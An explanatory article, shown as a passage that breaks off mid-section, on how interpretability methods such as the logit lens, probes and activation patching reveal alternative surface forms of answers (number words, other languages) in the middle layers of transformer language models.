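# Alternative surface forms of an answer across transformer layers

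## How intermediate layers are read as words

In research on language models, an alternative surface form is a way of writing an answer that differs from the model's final output, such as "eight" or 八 when the model outputs "8". Researchers find these forms by taking a model's internal state partway through its computation and converting it into words, a step the model itself performs only at the end. The words from the middle layers sometimes have the same meaning as the final output but are in another notation, language or script. Researchers disagree about whether this shows how the model arrives at its answer or only how the conversion behaves.

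### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes and generates text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) examines six open models with vocabularies of between about 128,000 and 201,000 tokens. A single word can take several tokens. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a teaching tool for non-experts.

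The vocabulary also contains many near-duplicates. Hu linked every pair of tokens whose input embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model) were similar enough, and 26 to 42% of the links joined tokens that differ only in capitalisation or surrounding spaces. Pairs such as "Book" and "book", or "8" and "eight", can be separate entries, each with its own score.

A transformer, the architecture behind all the models discussed below, replaces each token with a vector: 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2, 4,096 in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 48 in the first model and 36 in the second. Inside a layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block transforms the vector at each position separately. The layer does not overwrite the vector. It computes an output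 and adds it to what is already there:

h_l = h_(l−1) + F_l(h_(l−1))

where h_l is the vector after layer l and F_l is whatever layer l computes. The residual stream is this running vector, one for each token position. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper, describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. After the first layer it encodes little more than which token stands at that position.

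After the last layer, the model normalises the vector to a standard scale and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix W_U with one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a list of scores called logits. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, and the next token comes from that distribution. The model predicts a next token at every position of the input, not just the last. To generate more than one token, it appends the chosen token to the text and runs again.

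### The logit lens

The residual stream has the same length at every layer, so nothing prevents one from applying the unembedding early. A writer who goes by the name nostalgebraist did this with GPT-2 in a forum post, *interpreting GPT* (2020), and called the method the logit lens. For layer l the readout is

P_l = softmax(W_U · norm(h_l))

where norm is the model's own final normalisation. At the last layer the formula gives the real output distribution. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why models use words that the prompt forbids, includes a check of this for every prompt.

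What the formula does at earlier layers is easier to see from a derivation by Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. Since each layer only adds, the final vector equals h_l plus everything that the later layers contribute:

h_L = h_l + F_(l+1)(h_l) + … + F_L(h_(L−1))

The logit lens sets every term after h_l to zero, which gives the output the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. Those layers do add something, and the model never uses the intermediate distribution, so the phrase "belief at layer 20" is figurative.

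Applying the unembedding matrix W_U to an intermediate layer is not guaranteed to produce anything readable. nostalgebraist pointed out that one could build a network with exactly GPT-2's behaviour in which each layer first rotates the vector in some arbitrary way. The information would survive, but W_U would return gibberish from the middle layers. Two features of real transformers make this unlikely. Each layer adds to its input, so leaving the coordinates unchanged is very easy to learn, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. Still, training fits W_U only to the last layer. For that reason, *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a paper on how models choose between scripts, warns that readouts can be poorly calibrated, especially in early layers, and restricts its analysis to the last ten layers. Later methods add a correction. The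 tuned lens applies a learned affine map to each layer, and the Jacobian lens uses a layer's average effect on present and later outputs.

Researchers usually display the readouts as a heatmap of layers against token positions. In nostalgebraist's plots, the input tokens run along the bottom, the correct next tokens run along the top, and the vertical axis gives the layers from 0 to 47. Each cell shows the top-scoring token at that layer and position. The cell's colour gives the logit, and an outline marks cells whose top token matches the final one. Reading along the layer axis at a fixed position shows how a single prediction changes through the model. PatchLens swaps the axes, so each position has a row. The colour may also show probability, entropy or the rank of the final token among all candidates. Rank can be the most informative of these, because if the final token is "8" and "eight"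 leads at some layer, a plot of top tokens looks the same whether "8" ranks second or five-thousandth there.

A cell scores single tokens. When an answer spans several tokens, the usual workaround is to let the first token stand for the whole answer, as *Semantic Gravity Wells* does. A surface form with its own token is therefore easier to recognise in a readout than one the tokenizer splits.

### Gradual convergence as the default picture

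In GPT-2, nostalgebraist saw the intermediate predictions steadily approach the final output. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, later layers made shallow guesses with the right part of speech or register, and the guesses then improved. The distribution often came close to its final state long before the last layer. After "GPT-3, an", the early guesses included "enormous" and "massive", which were wrong but sensible. After "model with 175", the readout gave "million" and later a comma, while the real text had "billion". The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, shrank fairly smoothly towards zero. Belrose and colleagues summarized this finding by writing that the distributions "converge roughly monotonically to the final answer", meaning with few steps backwards.

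This became the default view of what depth does, and work on newer models has largely kept it. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, call their version "Guess-then-Refine". They applied the tuned lens to four open-weight models and found that the early guesses are mostly very common tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top guesses at the first layer but only about a third of the final predictions, and later layers changed almost 80% of those early guesses. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) restates the view that successive layers refine coarse guesses. Hu used the plain logit lens and found that the divergence from the final distribution falls gradually with depth in gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B. But in five of the six models, more than half of the tokens reached a stable top prediction only in the last quarter of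 the layers.

Individual tokens can trade places in the ranking even while the average distance from the final output falls steadily. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Gupta and colleagues found that the top option in Pythia-6.9B kept switching from layer to layer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports similar flips between "yes" and "no" when models answer questions about images, with more flips when the image is noisy or the object inconspicuous. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes the narrowing towards the final output but notes exceptions. The 2020 post had already shown a different irregularity. Given a passage that repeats the words "when people say plasma", GPT-2 predicted the second "plasma" correctly, but the word reached the top of the readout only in the very last layers, although the model must have kept it available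 in some form.

### The same answer in another form

Intermediate layers can favor a different form of the same answer. For example, a competent model completes the prompt "13=5+" with "8", but in the middle layers "eight" may score as high as "8" or higher, even though nothing in the prompt calls for an English word. Only in later layers does the digit score clearly higher. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested Meta's Llama-3 on 1,123 such simple equations. On average, the numeral and the number word had similar log probabilities until around layer 25, after which the numeral dominated.

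An answer value is what an answer means, regardless of wording, such as the number eight or the concept "book". A surface form is one way of writing that value, so "8", "eight" and 八 are surface forms of the same value. Switching from "eight" to "8" changes only the surface form, while switching from "yes" to "no", or from option A to option C, changes the value.

The distinction affects what counts as a hit. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) describes a search for intermediate results inside a model as it evaluates expressions such as "2 + 3 * 3 =". A layer counted as a hit if its ten highest-scoring tokens included the expected number in any of several forms, such as "11", "eleven" or "eleventh". A search for numerals alone would have missed layers where only the word ranked high.

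A detour is a stretch of layers in which the readout favours a surface form other than the one the model finally writes. In a handover, "eight" leads first and "8" replaces it once, for good. In a return, "8" leads, loses the lead to "eight", and regains it. An overlap is a stretch in which the two score about equally, with no clear leader. With invented probabilities for a model of 32 layers that ends by writing "8", the patterns look like this:

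| Pattern | Form | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handover | "8" | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| | "eight" | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Overlap | "8" | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| | "eight" | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Return | "8" | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| | "eight" | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

Only the return is strictly non-monotonic, because it is the only pattern in which the final form loses the lead and then regains it. Yet the probability of "8" dips at layer 20 in all three patterns. Probabilities sum to 1, so the probability of "8" can fall even while its score rises, if another token's score rises faster. A dip in the final form's probability is therefore weak evidence of a return. To identify one, we have to know which form led at each layer.

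By these definitions, Wu and colleagues' arithmetic result is an overlap. Their result for Chinese text is a handover, with the English token outscoring its Chinese equivalent from layer 17 to layer 31. Both results are averages over many prompts, and an overlap in the average could hide some prompts where the word clearly led and others where the digit did.

Kongmanee (2025) measured two layers in GPT-2 on a question-answering task, the layer at which the model first predicts the correct token and the later layer at which that prediction becomes final. A gap between them is a cruder sign of a possible return, because the correct token may have lost the lead in between. But any token could have displaced it, and this counts as a return only if that token was another form of the same value.

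### Probes and patching

A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict a chosen property, such as the last digit of a sum, from the hidden state at one layer. If the probe succeeds on examples outside its training set, the hidden state encodes that property in a form a linear model can recover, even if no matching token ranks high in the readout. The probe's success does not establish that the transformer uses the information.

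Probes can detect an answer several layers before the logit lens does. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that in a 36-layer model, probes recovered the answer digit with more than 80% accuracy from around layer 24, while the logit lens extracted little useful information before layer 30.

Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from another run, to test whether the output changes to match the other run's. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which yields "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which yields "Rome". If a state copied from the first run makes the second run produce "Paris", that state was sufficient to transfer the answer.

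Gupta and colleagues used the method to check a pattern they had first seen through the tuned lens. They copied states from a sentiment task, where the answer is "positive" or "negative", into runs on MMLU questions, where it is A, B, C or D. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter when they patched the early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched the later ones. The layers where this change occurred closely matched those the tuned lens had indicated, which is good evidence that in this case the readout tracked something real in the model.

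Different methods do not always agree so closely on the layer at which an answer appears. For one multiplication task, Joshua Batson reported in a forum comment that patching in another answer had very little effect at layer 20 but its full effect by layer 24, when the logit lens readout had barely begun to change. A probe was about as confident at layer 5 as at layer 20, even though he judged that layer 5 was long before the model had done the calculation.

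When a middle layer decodes to "eight" before the model outputs "8", the detour may be in the model or only in the readout. The residual stream may contain something specific to the English word. It may equally contain the number eight in a format that belongs to no notation, which the unembedding matrix W_U, trained to read the final layer, happens to score higher for "eight" than for "8".

The second is whether the model uses the alternative form. Even a genuine trace of the word "eight" could be a by-product that later layers don't use. The logit lens cannot settle this alone. *The Latin Substrate* treats its readouts as a sign of what one can decode, not as direct causal evidence, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the method correlational. Interventions such as patching provide more direct evidence, but they require access to a model's weights and hidden states, which is why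 nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models.

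## Digits and number words in the middle layers

Arithmetic gives the cleanest comparison between two surface forms of one answer, because the correct value is unambiguous and, for small numbers, each form is usually a single token. A readout can therefore score "8" and "eight" side by side at every layer. Larger numbers are harder to compare because a vocabulary may contain a token for 442, but "four hundred and forty-two" takes several, and its first word also names a different number.

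### A tie between numeral and word

Wu and colleagues tested Llama-3 on equations of the form a=b+c or a=b*c, where a and b have at most two digits and c is a single digit from 1 to 9. They gave the model everything before c, and found a tie between the numeral and the word for c up to around layer 25 of 32.

The tie falls short of what their hypothesis predicts. They propose that a model routes different kinds of input through a shared space anchored by tokens of its dominant language, so they expected hidden states on arithmetic to lie close to English number words. In the middle layers, hidden states on Chinese text are clearly closer to the English token than to the Chinese one, but hidden states on arithmetic are only about as close to the English word as to the digit. Even that tie needs explaining, because people almost never write expressions like "13=5+eight".

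Wu and colleagues write that Llama-3's hidden states are often closest to English tokens on arithmetic expressions, so some prompts probably contain a switch from the word to the numeral even if the average doesn't show it. Averaging log probabilities also gives great weight to very small probabilities. A token with probability 0.5 on one prompt and 0.0001 on another has the same average as a token with probability 0.007 on both, so two tokens can have equal curves but different scores on a typical prompt. A tie also means little in layers where neither form is readable. In the Chinese experiment, both tokens scored no better than chance in the early layers, so their curves would coincide there.

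In the same study, Wu and colleagues also compared whole expressions. They translated right-hand sides such as "5+3" into English ("five plus three") and measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states of the two versions. Exact translations had very similar hidden states, as expected given that "5" and "five" already have similar input embeddings. Other pairs, such as "5+3" and "two plus six", share a value but no number. The 13,293 pairs of this kind were more similar on average than about 1.25 million pairs with different values, so the hidden states may encode something about the value that doesn't depend on notation. However, expressions with the same value also tend to contain numbers of similar size, which could account for part of the effect.

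### A path plotted on twenty tokens

Wu and colleagues also plotted the path of hidden states through the layers using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They fitted these directions to 20 rows of the unembedding matrix, ten for number words and ten for numerals, and used them as the plot's axes. They then plotted the last position's hidden state at every layer for 100 random prompts of the form "a=b+". In the intermediate layers, the paths pass through the region that the English number words occupy.

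It is easy to read too much into such a plot. Write V for the matrix whose columns are the plotted directions, h for a hidden state and u for a token's row in the unembedding. The squared distance between them splits into two parts:

|h − u|² = |Vᵀ(h − u)|² + |r|²

where r is whatever part of h − u lies outside the plotted directions. The plot shows only the first term. Twenty points span at most 19 directions, Llama-3-8B has 4,096, and a figure has room for two or three. A hidden state can therefore sit on top of "eight" in the picture and be far from it in the full space. The choice of axes adds a further problem. They capture how number tokens differ from one another and nothing else, yet every hidden state lands somewhere on the plot, including one that contains nothing numerical at all.

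*The Shape of Addition* shows how much information a projection can lose. The paper fitted PCA directly to the final-layer hidden states of a model doing sums, and the first two components accounted for about 18% of the variance. A plot of these components still separated the ten digits, but it merged states that differed in the carry, which other methods kept apart. No other pair of axes could have captured more of the variance, so axes fitted to token vectors can only do as well or worse. The paper repeated its main distance measurements in all 2,560 dimensions.

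For Llama-3, the logit lens provides such a check, since a token's logit is the dot product of its unembedding row with the whole normalised vector. The word and the numeral tie on this measure. This tie is better evidence than the plot, which suggests a detour through English, because the logit lens uses all the dimensions.

### When the correct number becomes readable

The meaning of a tie before layer 25 depends on whether the answer was readable in any form by then. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) tested 1,000 sums on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a version of the model that correctly answers about 97% of additions of up to six digits. Each sum added two three-digit numbers and had a three-digit total, which Llama-3 writes as one token. Yan recorded the first layer at which the correct total became the top token of the logit lens. This never happened before layer 23. The paper gives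 the end of the range as layer 31 in one place and 32 in another, and the most common layer as 30 and later as 28. With either set of figures, the correct total usually reached the top within the last few layers.

These depths fit the earlier result quite well. The numeral's lead over the word starts to grow at around layer 25, and correct totals start to rank first at around layer 23. The prompts and model versions differ, but in both results the written answer rises in roughly the last quarter of the network.

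Linear probes on the same model succeeded at earlier layers. Yan trained one probe per layer to identify a problem's total within a narrow range, such as 500 to 509. Accuracy rose sharply around layer 16 and stayed near 100% from layer 19. Probes that predicted whether a column of digits produces a carry reached the same accuracy at the same depth. On these figures, the total is available at least four layers before the lens shows it, and more often about ten.

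That comparison makes the probes look better than they are. A probe that separates the totals from 500 to 509 chooses among ten options, while the lens ranks its top token against the entire vocabulary. The ten totals also differ only in their last digit, so the probe can succeed without any information about the hundreds or tens. When Yan trained separate probes for each digit of a three-digit total, accuracy improved from the middle layers on but levelled off only after about layer 28. By that standard, the gap between probe and lens in Llama-3 nearly disappears.

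*The Shape of Addition* offers a fairer test, because its probes and its lens have the same target, a single digit. The authors used Qwen3-4B, the 36-layer model in which probes read the digit about six layers before the lens did, and gave it 10,000 problems that each add three ten-digit numbers. Qwen3 writes each digit as a separate token, from left to right, so each digit of the total has its own hidden state. The authors stopped each answer at the first mistake, so every hidden state they analysed followed a correct beginning. Probe and lens accuracy were both near chance up to layer 23, and from layer 30 the lens's accuracy rose steeply to match that of the probes. The authors describe the same sequence for sums of four numbers.

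The paper takes the lag as proof that the representation in the layers between is "orthogonal or unaligned" with the token directions, and that later layers rotate it into place. However, the comparison doesn't measure any angle, and a lens can miss a digit for other reasons. Both this paper and Yan's describe the lens as multiplication by the unembedding, without mentioning the final normalisation. That may be shorthand, but if the lens did omit this step, the omission could explain some of the lag, since normalisation in these models gives each coordinate its own learned weight and can change which token ranks first.

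A digit near the top of an early layer's readout can also mislead, because it may only reflect the input. In Qwen3-4B, the hidden states through layer 23 formed ten large clusters, one for each possible value of the digit the model had just written. The vector at that position starts as the embedding of that digit.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, found the same confusion of inputs and answers on a larger scale. They studied GPT-NeoX-20B, a 44-layer model from 2022, with prompts such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =". Each set had 500 problems, and all numbers were at most 520 so that each had its own token. They decoded the residual stream twice in every layer, after the attention block and after the feed-forward block.

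In the readouts after the feed-forward blocks, the total probability of numeric tokens jumped at around layer 9, but for many layers those numbers had little to do with the answer. On these larger problems, the correct sum emerged around layers 35 to 40, and a numeric token ranked first only in the last layer. On problems with numbers up to 99, the correct sum appeared from layer 26 and ranked first by layers 32 to 34. Because easy and hard sums differed by several layers in the same model, quoting any single layer as the point where "the answer" appears could be misleading.

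In the readouts after attention at layers 9, 12, 14 and 21, between 87% and 99% of the probability lay on numeric tokens. The first number in the problem was the top token at some layer in 49% of cases, and the second in 45%. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that attention was copying the inputs to the final position. At layer 37 the readout after attention gave "+" with an average probability of 0.99, and at layer 43, just before the end, it usually gave "answ", a fragment of "answer". None of these tokens is a surface form of the total. A numeral that appears, disappears and returns in such a readout has not passed through a number word in between.

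GPT-NeoX also seems to reverse the order expected in a handover from "eight" to "8", where the value is in place before the notation changes. Its readouts favour numbers in general long before they favour the right number. This doesn't contradict the Llama-3 result, because GPT-NeoX is an old model and Baeumel and colleagues did not compare numerals with number words, but it suggests that the order may vary with the model and the prompt.

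### A count that the digit scores barely reflect

The widest gap between probe and lens appears in counting tasks. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, gave several open models short passages with questions such as "How many cats are in the passage? Answer with just the number." A linear probe on Qwen3-8B predicted the count with an R² above 0.99 in most layers. R² is the share of the variation in the true counts that the predictions explain, and 1 is perfect.

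The logit lens did far worse on the same model, even though Garcia restricted its output to the numbers from 1 to 20. On hidden states averaged over the mentions of the animal, where the probe did best, the lens's accuracy was at most 23.4%. At the last position, from which the model produces its answer, the lens's accuracy peaked at 41.6% in layer 26.

Garcia's explanation is geometric. Suppose the hidden state is h₀ + c·w, where c is the count, w is the direction that encodes it and h₀ is everything else. Leaving normalisation aside, the logit of digit k, whose row in the unembedding is e_k, is then

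e_k · h₀ + c (e_k · w)

If w is at right angles to e_k, the second term is zero and the digit gets the same score whatever the count. Garcia measured the cosine between the probe's direction and the rows of the number tokens, where 0 means a right angle and 1 the same direction. The average was 0.016, with no layer above 0.032. Random directions in a space of this size give about 0.013. A probe for the token the model was about to write gave 0.115, so high dimensionality alone doesn't force the cosine down to chance.

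Training may leave the count there because a digit's row learns from every context in which that digit comes next, and most of these are dates, list items and the like. Garcia argues that counting makes up too small a share to pull the row towards the count direction. Fine-tuning results partly support this. Training the digit rows on arithmetic for 3,000 steps hardly changed the cosine, whereas training on counting examples raised it from 0.007 to 0.028.

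To test whether the digit rows were the obstacle, Garcia retrained only the nine rows for the digits 1 to 9 (36,864 weights) and left the rest of Qwen3-8B as it was. With the answer restricted to those nine tokens, accuracy rose from 13.7% to 60.7%. The hidden states had not changed, so they must already have contained the information that made the improvement possible. When the retrained model could write freely, however, it still scored 0% because it began its reply with something other than a digit.

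That failure suggests a simpler reason for low digit scores. Before any repair, a token such as a newline, a space or a punctuation mark scored higher than every digit on all 600 test prompts. If the model is about to start a new line or a sentence of reasoning, "8" will score poorly at that position even if the hidden state encodes eight well.

Several findings in the paper, a single-author preprint, weaken the geometric account as an explanation of why models miscount. On more natural passages the cosine was just as close to zero, at 0.015, but Qwen3-8B got 88.7% of the counts right. On single-digit addition the lens picked the correct digit 95% of the time without any repair. The cosine also depends on how one defines the count direction. A probe's weights specify how to read the count out of a hidden state, which can differ from the direction in which hidden states move as the count grows.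 When Garcia used the difference between average hidden states, which is closer to the direction of movement, the cosine was 0.038, which is small but about three times the random level.

Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. In one analysis of the unmodified model, the correct digit ranks between 9th and 93rd in the vocabulary, depending on the count. In another analysis of the same task, its median rank at the final layer is around 55,000. The probe already had an R² of 0.977 at layer 0, where the model has had almost no opportunity to count anything, so the probe may be partly reading a cue that correlates with the count. Batson's multiplication probe raises the same suspicion because it was confident long before the model could have done the calculation.

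The narrower claim holds despite these objections. The retrained rows and the six-layer lag in Qwen3-4B both show that a hidden state can contain a number while the matching digit token gets a low score. A low score for "8" in a middle layer is therefore no evidence that the eight is missing or that the model has replaced it with something else.

### A number without a notation

If the number is present but neither "8" nor "eight" clearly ranks first, the hidden state must encode it in some other way. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, proposed one such format based on Llama 3 8B's addition errors. When the model added seven numbers, most of its errors were multiples of 10 or 100. For a correct total of 833, it was more likely to write 823 or 633 than 834. A model that stored totals as points on a number line should make small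 errors more often than large ones, but these errors looked as if the model had changed a single digit.

To test the idea, Levy and Geva fed in numbers up to 2,000 and trained probes that place each digit t on a circle:

circle(t) = (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

Each digit has its own circle, one for the units, another for the tens, and so on, and the angle on each circle gives the digit. In tests on numbers outside the training set, this method recovered every digit correctly 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over layers from 3 upwards. Most other bases gave 20% or less, and treating the whole number as a position on a single large circle succeeded in under 1% of cases. The base-10 result is more surprising for Llama 3, which has a single token for every number up to 999, so a number like 375 is not split into digits in the input.

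Levy and Geva also report evidence that the probes, trained only on numerals, work on number words. If that holds up, "8" and "eight" share part of their representation, and a middle layer could represent the value eight without specifying either spelling. Yan's results are loosely consistent with this. A probe trained to read the hundreds digit of a sum scored above 80% on products and between 60% and 70% on differences, so at least part of the format is shared across operations.

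The unembedding could in principle read a digit from a circle, since a row that pointed towards eight's place on the units circle would score highest when the digit is eight. The rows for "8" and "eight" could both point partly that way. The two tokens' scores would then rise together, producing a tie like the one in Llama-3 without any English word in the computation. This is a conjecture. Levy and Geva studied numbers the model had just received as input, while the tie concerns a number it was about to output.

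### Looking for a digit that leads, yields and returns

Wu and colleagues compare numerals and number words layer by layer and report no return to an earlier form. In their curves for Llama-3, the two forms overlap and then the numeral leads.

The other experiments could hardly have detected a number word overtaking the numeral. Yan, Garcia and *The Shape of Addition* score only the numeral. Baeumel and colleagues track the correct total and the numeric tokens as a group. The search for intermediate results in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* accepts number words, but it counts a numeral and a word as the same hit, so it can't show which of them led.

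In Yan's 1,000 sums, the correct total never ranked first before layer 23, so any return among the top tokens could only have happened in the last ten layers. Yan recorded when the total first reached the top but not whether it stayed there, so it is unknown whether a return happened.

Garcia's lens results also contain a reversal, but in the answer's value rather than its surface form. At the last position, the lens was right on 41.6% of prompts at layer 26 but on 38.6% at the output. Since Garcia compared only numerals, the correct number must have lost its lead to a different number on at least some prompts.

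Averaging could also hide returns in the Llama-3 experiment. If the word overtakes the digit at layer 18 in one prompt and at layer 22 in another, a mean over 1,123 prompts shows little sign of either change, and a mixture of such cases would look roughly like a tie. The published curves don't show whether the prompts were such a mixture or the two forms stayed level throughout each prompt.

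## Other languages and scripts in the middle layers

In arithmetic, the number word at best ranks as high as the numeral. When the alternatives are in different languages, the form the model doesn't output often ranks higher across many layers than the one it does. Comparing languages takes more care because translations can differ in token count and some tokens belong to more than one language.

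### "Flower" before 花

Most later work builds on an experiment by Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) in *Do Llamas Work in English?* They studied Llama-2, Meta's 2023 model family, in versions with 32, 40 and 80 layers. Its training text is almost 90% English and only 0.13% Chinese, though that is still 2.6 billion tokens of Chinese. They asked whether such a model passes through English even when neither the question nor the answer is in English.

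One of their prompts lists four French words with Chinese translations, followed by a fifth word without one. It ends like this:

Français: "montagne" - 中文: "山"
Français: "fleur" - 中文: "

Wendler and colleagues gave the smallest Llama-2 a prompt with the French word for "flower", followed by 中文 ("Chinese") and an open quotation mark, so the expected next word was 花 ("flower"). They applied the logit lens at the last position. The intermediate layers decoded to the English word "flower", which appears nowhere in the prompt, and the final layer ranked 花 first. The French word did not reappear in the layers before that. Across the translation prompts, the word in the input language had zero probability throughout.

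Two other tasks used the same words. In the repetition task, the model has to copy a word in the same language. In the cloze task, it has to name something from its description, such as a thing that grows in gardens and that people often give as a gift.

To compare the two languages directly, Wendler and colleagues searched Llama-2's vocabulary for Chinese words that are a single token and have a single-token English translation. They found 139, mostly nouns. They also translated the words into German, French and Russian, and discarded any translation that begins with the same token as the English word, such as the French "photographier". Most of the remaining translations take several tokens, so the researchers added up the probabilities of every token that could begin the word. This overstates a word's probability, because a token such as "f" counts towards "flower" but also begins thousands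 of other words. The Chinese results are the least affected by this problem.

In both the translation and cloze tasks, neither the English nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply around the middle and declined, while the Chinese word's rose slowly, overtook it, and climbed sharply over the last five layers. In the 80-layer model, English dominated from layer 41 to layer 70 and Chinese from layer 71. The curves have the same shape in all three model sizes, but they average over 353 translation prompts and 139 cloze prompts, so individual prompts may not show the same switch from English to Chinese. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern.

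The readout also had low entropy while English was the most probable language. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, and a uniform distribution over Llama-2's 32,000 tokens would have about 15 bits. In the largest model, the readout's entropy was around 14 bits in the first half of the layers, then fell to 1 or 2 bits, equivalent to between two and four equally likely tokens. It rose only slightly when the probability moved from English to Chinese. So the answer value seems to become fixed in the readout well before the language does.

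The repetition task is harder to explain, because copying a French word requires no translation, yet the English word still rose first for French, German and Russian. For Chinese, the two forms overlapped, rising together, with the Chinese word sometimes faster. Wendler and colleagues suggest that tokenization explains the difference, since all the Chinese words had their own token but only 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian ones did. Their Estonian results don't fit this explanation well. Only one of 99 Estonian words was a single token, but when the smallest Llama-2 copied them, the Estonian word overtook the English one already in the intermediate layers, much as in Chinese.

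### Running text

A list of translated word pairs is an unusual kind of prompt and might itself encourage a model to translate. Wu and colleagues therefore ran Llama-3 on 1,000 truncated passages from Chinese Wikipedia. They compared the score of the Chinese token that came next in the article with that of the first token of its English translation. The shift from English to Chinese mentioned earlier comes from this test, so it also occurs in ordinary prose with no mention of translation.

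In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, 720 per model. For each word, they checked whether its English equivalent appeared in the decoded layers. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat on a lake, "eau", "lac" and "soleil" first appeared as "water", "lake" and "sun", but "du" and "le" had no English precursor. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first in all four models. Prepositions, articles and conjunctions rarely did in Llama-3.1-70B and Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model from Cohere.

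The proportion of words that came through English varied by model. In Mandarin it was 71% for Google's Gemma-2-27B, 69% for Mixtral-8x22B, 55% for Llama-3.1-70B and 41% for Aya-23-35B. The Mandarin figures are easier to interpret than the Dutch ones because Dutch shares some spellings with English. If "water" is the top word in a middle layer and the model then writes the Dutch word "water", the readout could be in either language.

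The ranking matches the number of languages each model was trained on, by Schut and colleagues' count: one for Gemma, five for Mixtral, eight for Llama and 23 for Aya. They consider this only part of the explanation, since Mixtral used English more than Llama even in French and German, which were well represented in both models' training data. They suggest that smaller models may depend more on English. But Mixtral is smaller than Llama-3.1-70B only in the number of parameters it uses for a given token, and has about twice as many in total.

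Their measure establishes that a detour took place, but it can't distinguish a handover from a return because it doesn't record whether the final word had already led in an earlier layer. It may also count an English word that belongs to a later token than the one the model is about to produce. In one Dutch example, "growing" appeared in the readout several tokens before the model wrote the corresponding verb, "kweken".

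### Models with a different main language

If English leads because it dominates the training data, a model trained mostly on another language should have a different language in the middle. Wu and colleagues tested this with a measure that covers the whole vocabulary. For a hidden state h and a language z, they computed

p(z | h) ∝ Σ_w p(z | w) · P_l(w)

where P_l(w) is the logit lens probability of token w at layer l. The term p(z | w) is the probability that a token w comes from a text in language z, which they estimated from a large collection of web pages in many languages. They then averaged the result over 10,000 English and Chinese sentences from Wikipedia.

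Llama-2 and Llama-3 followed the expected pattern on Chinese text, with English ahead in the intermediate layers and Chinese ahead only in the final ones. The pattern reversed in Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese. On English text, its intermediate layers were closer to Chinese and its last layers to English. The reversal indicates that there is nothing special about English as such. However, the measure counts every token of a language regardless of meaning, so it shows a shift between languages but not whether the Chinese tokens in the intermediate layers were translations of the English word in the last layers.

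BLOOM, a multilingual model trained on a fairly even mix of languages, had no clear language in its middle layers, where the highest-scoring tokens were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning. Wu and colleagues compared hidden states for 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. In every model they tested, including BLOOM, the hidden states of translations were more similar than those of unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers. A model can therefore have similar hidden states for the same content in two languages without the logit lens showing a word from either.

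Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026), in *LINGUAMAP*, also found no lean towards English in BLOOM, but found one in Qwen-3-32B that lasted until the final layers. They decoded the top token at each position and layer, joined the tokens into words and used a program to identify each word's language from its characters. Their prompts were MMLU questions in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

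Both findings need qualifying. On average, Qwen-3-32B answered MMLU questions in the language of the prompt only 45% of the time, and only 8% of the time when the instructions were in English but the question was not. When the model was going to answer in English anyway, an English word in a middle layer is an early appearance of the final form. BLOOM scored about 16% on MMLU, so its missing pivot may be due as much to its inability to do the task as to balanced training. Tamo and colleagues tracked languages, not answers, so their curves can show at most a shift from one language to another.

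### Two languages in the middle

Japanese models allow a finer comparison, because developers have both adapted English-centred models to Japanese and trained new ones on English and Japanese equally. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama-2 with two Japanese models, Swallow and LLM-jp. All three have 13 billion parameters and 40 layers. Swallow is Llama-2 after further training on 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from the start on equal amounts of the two languages.

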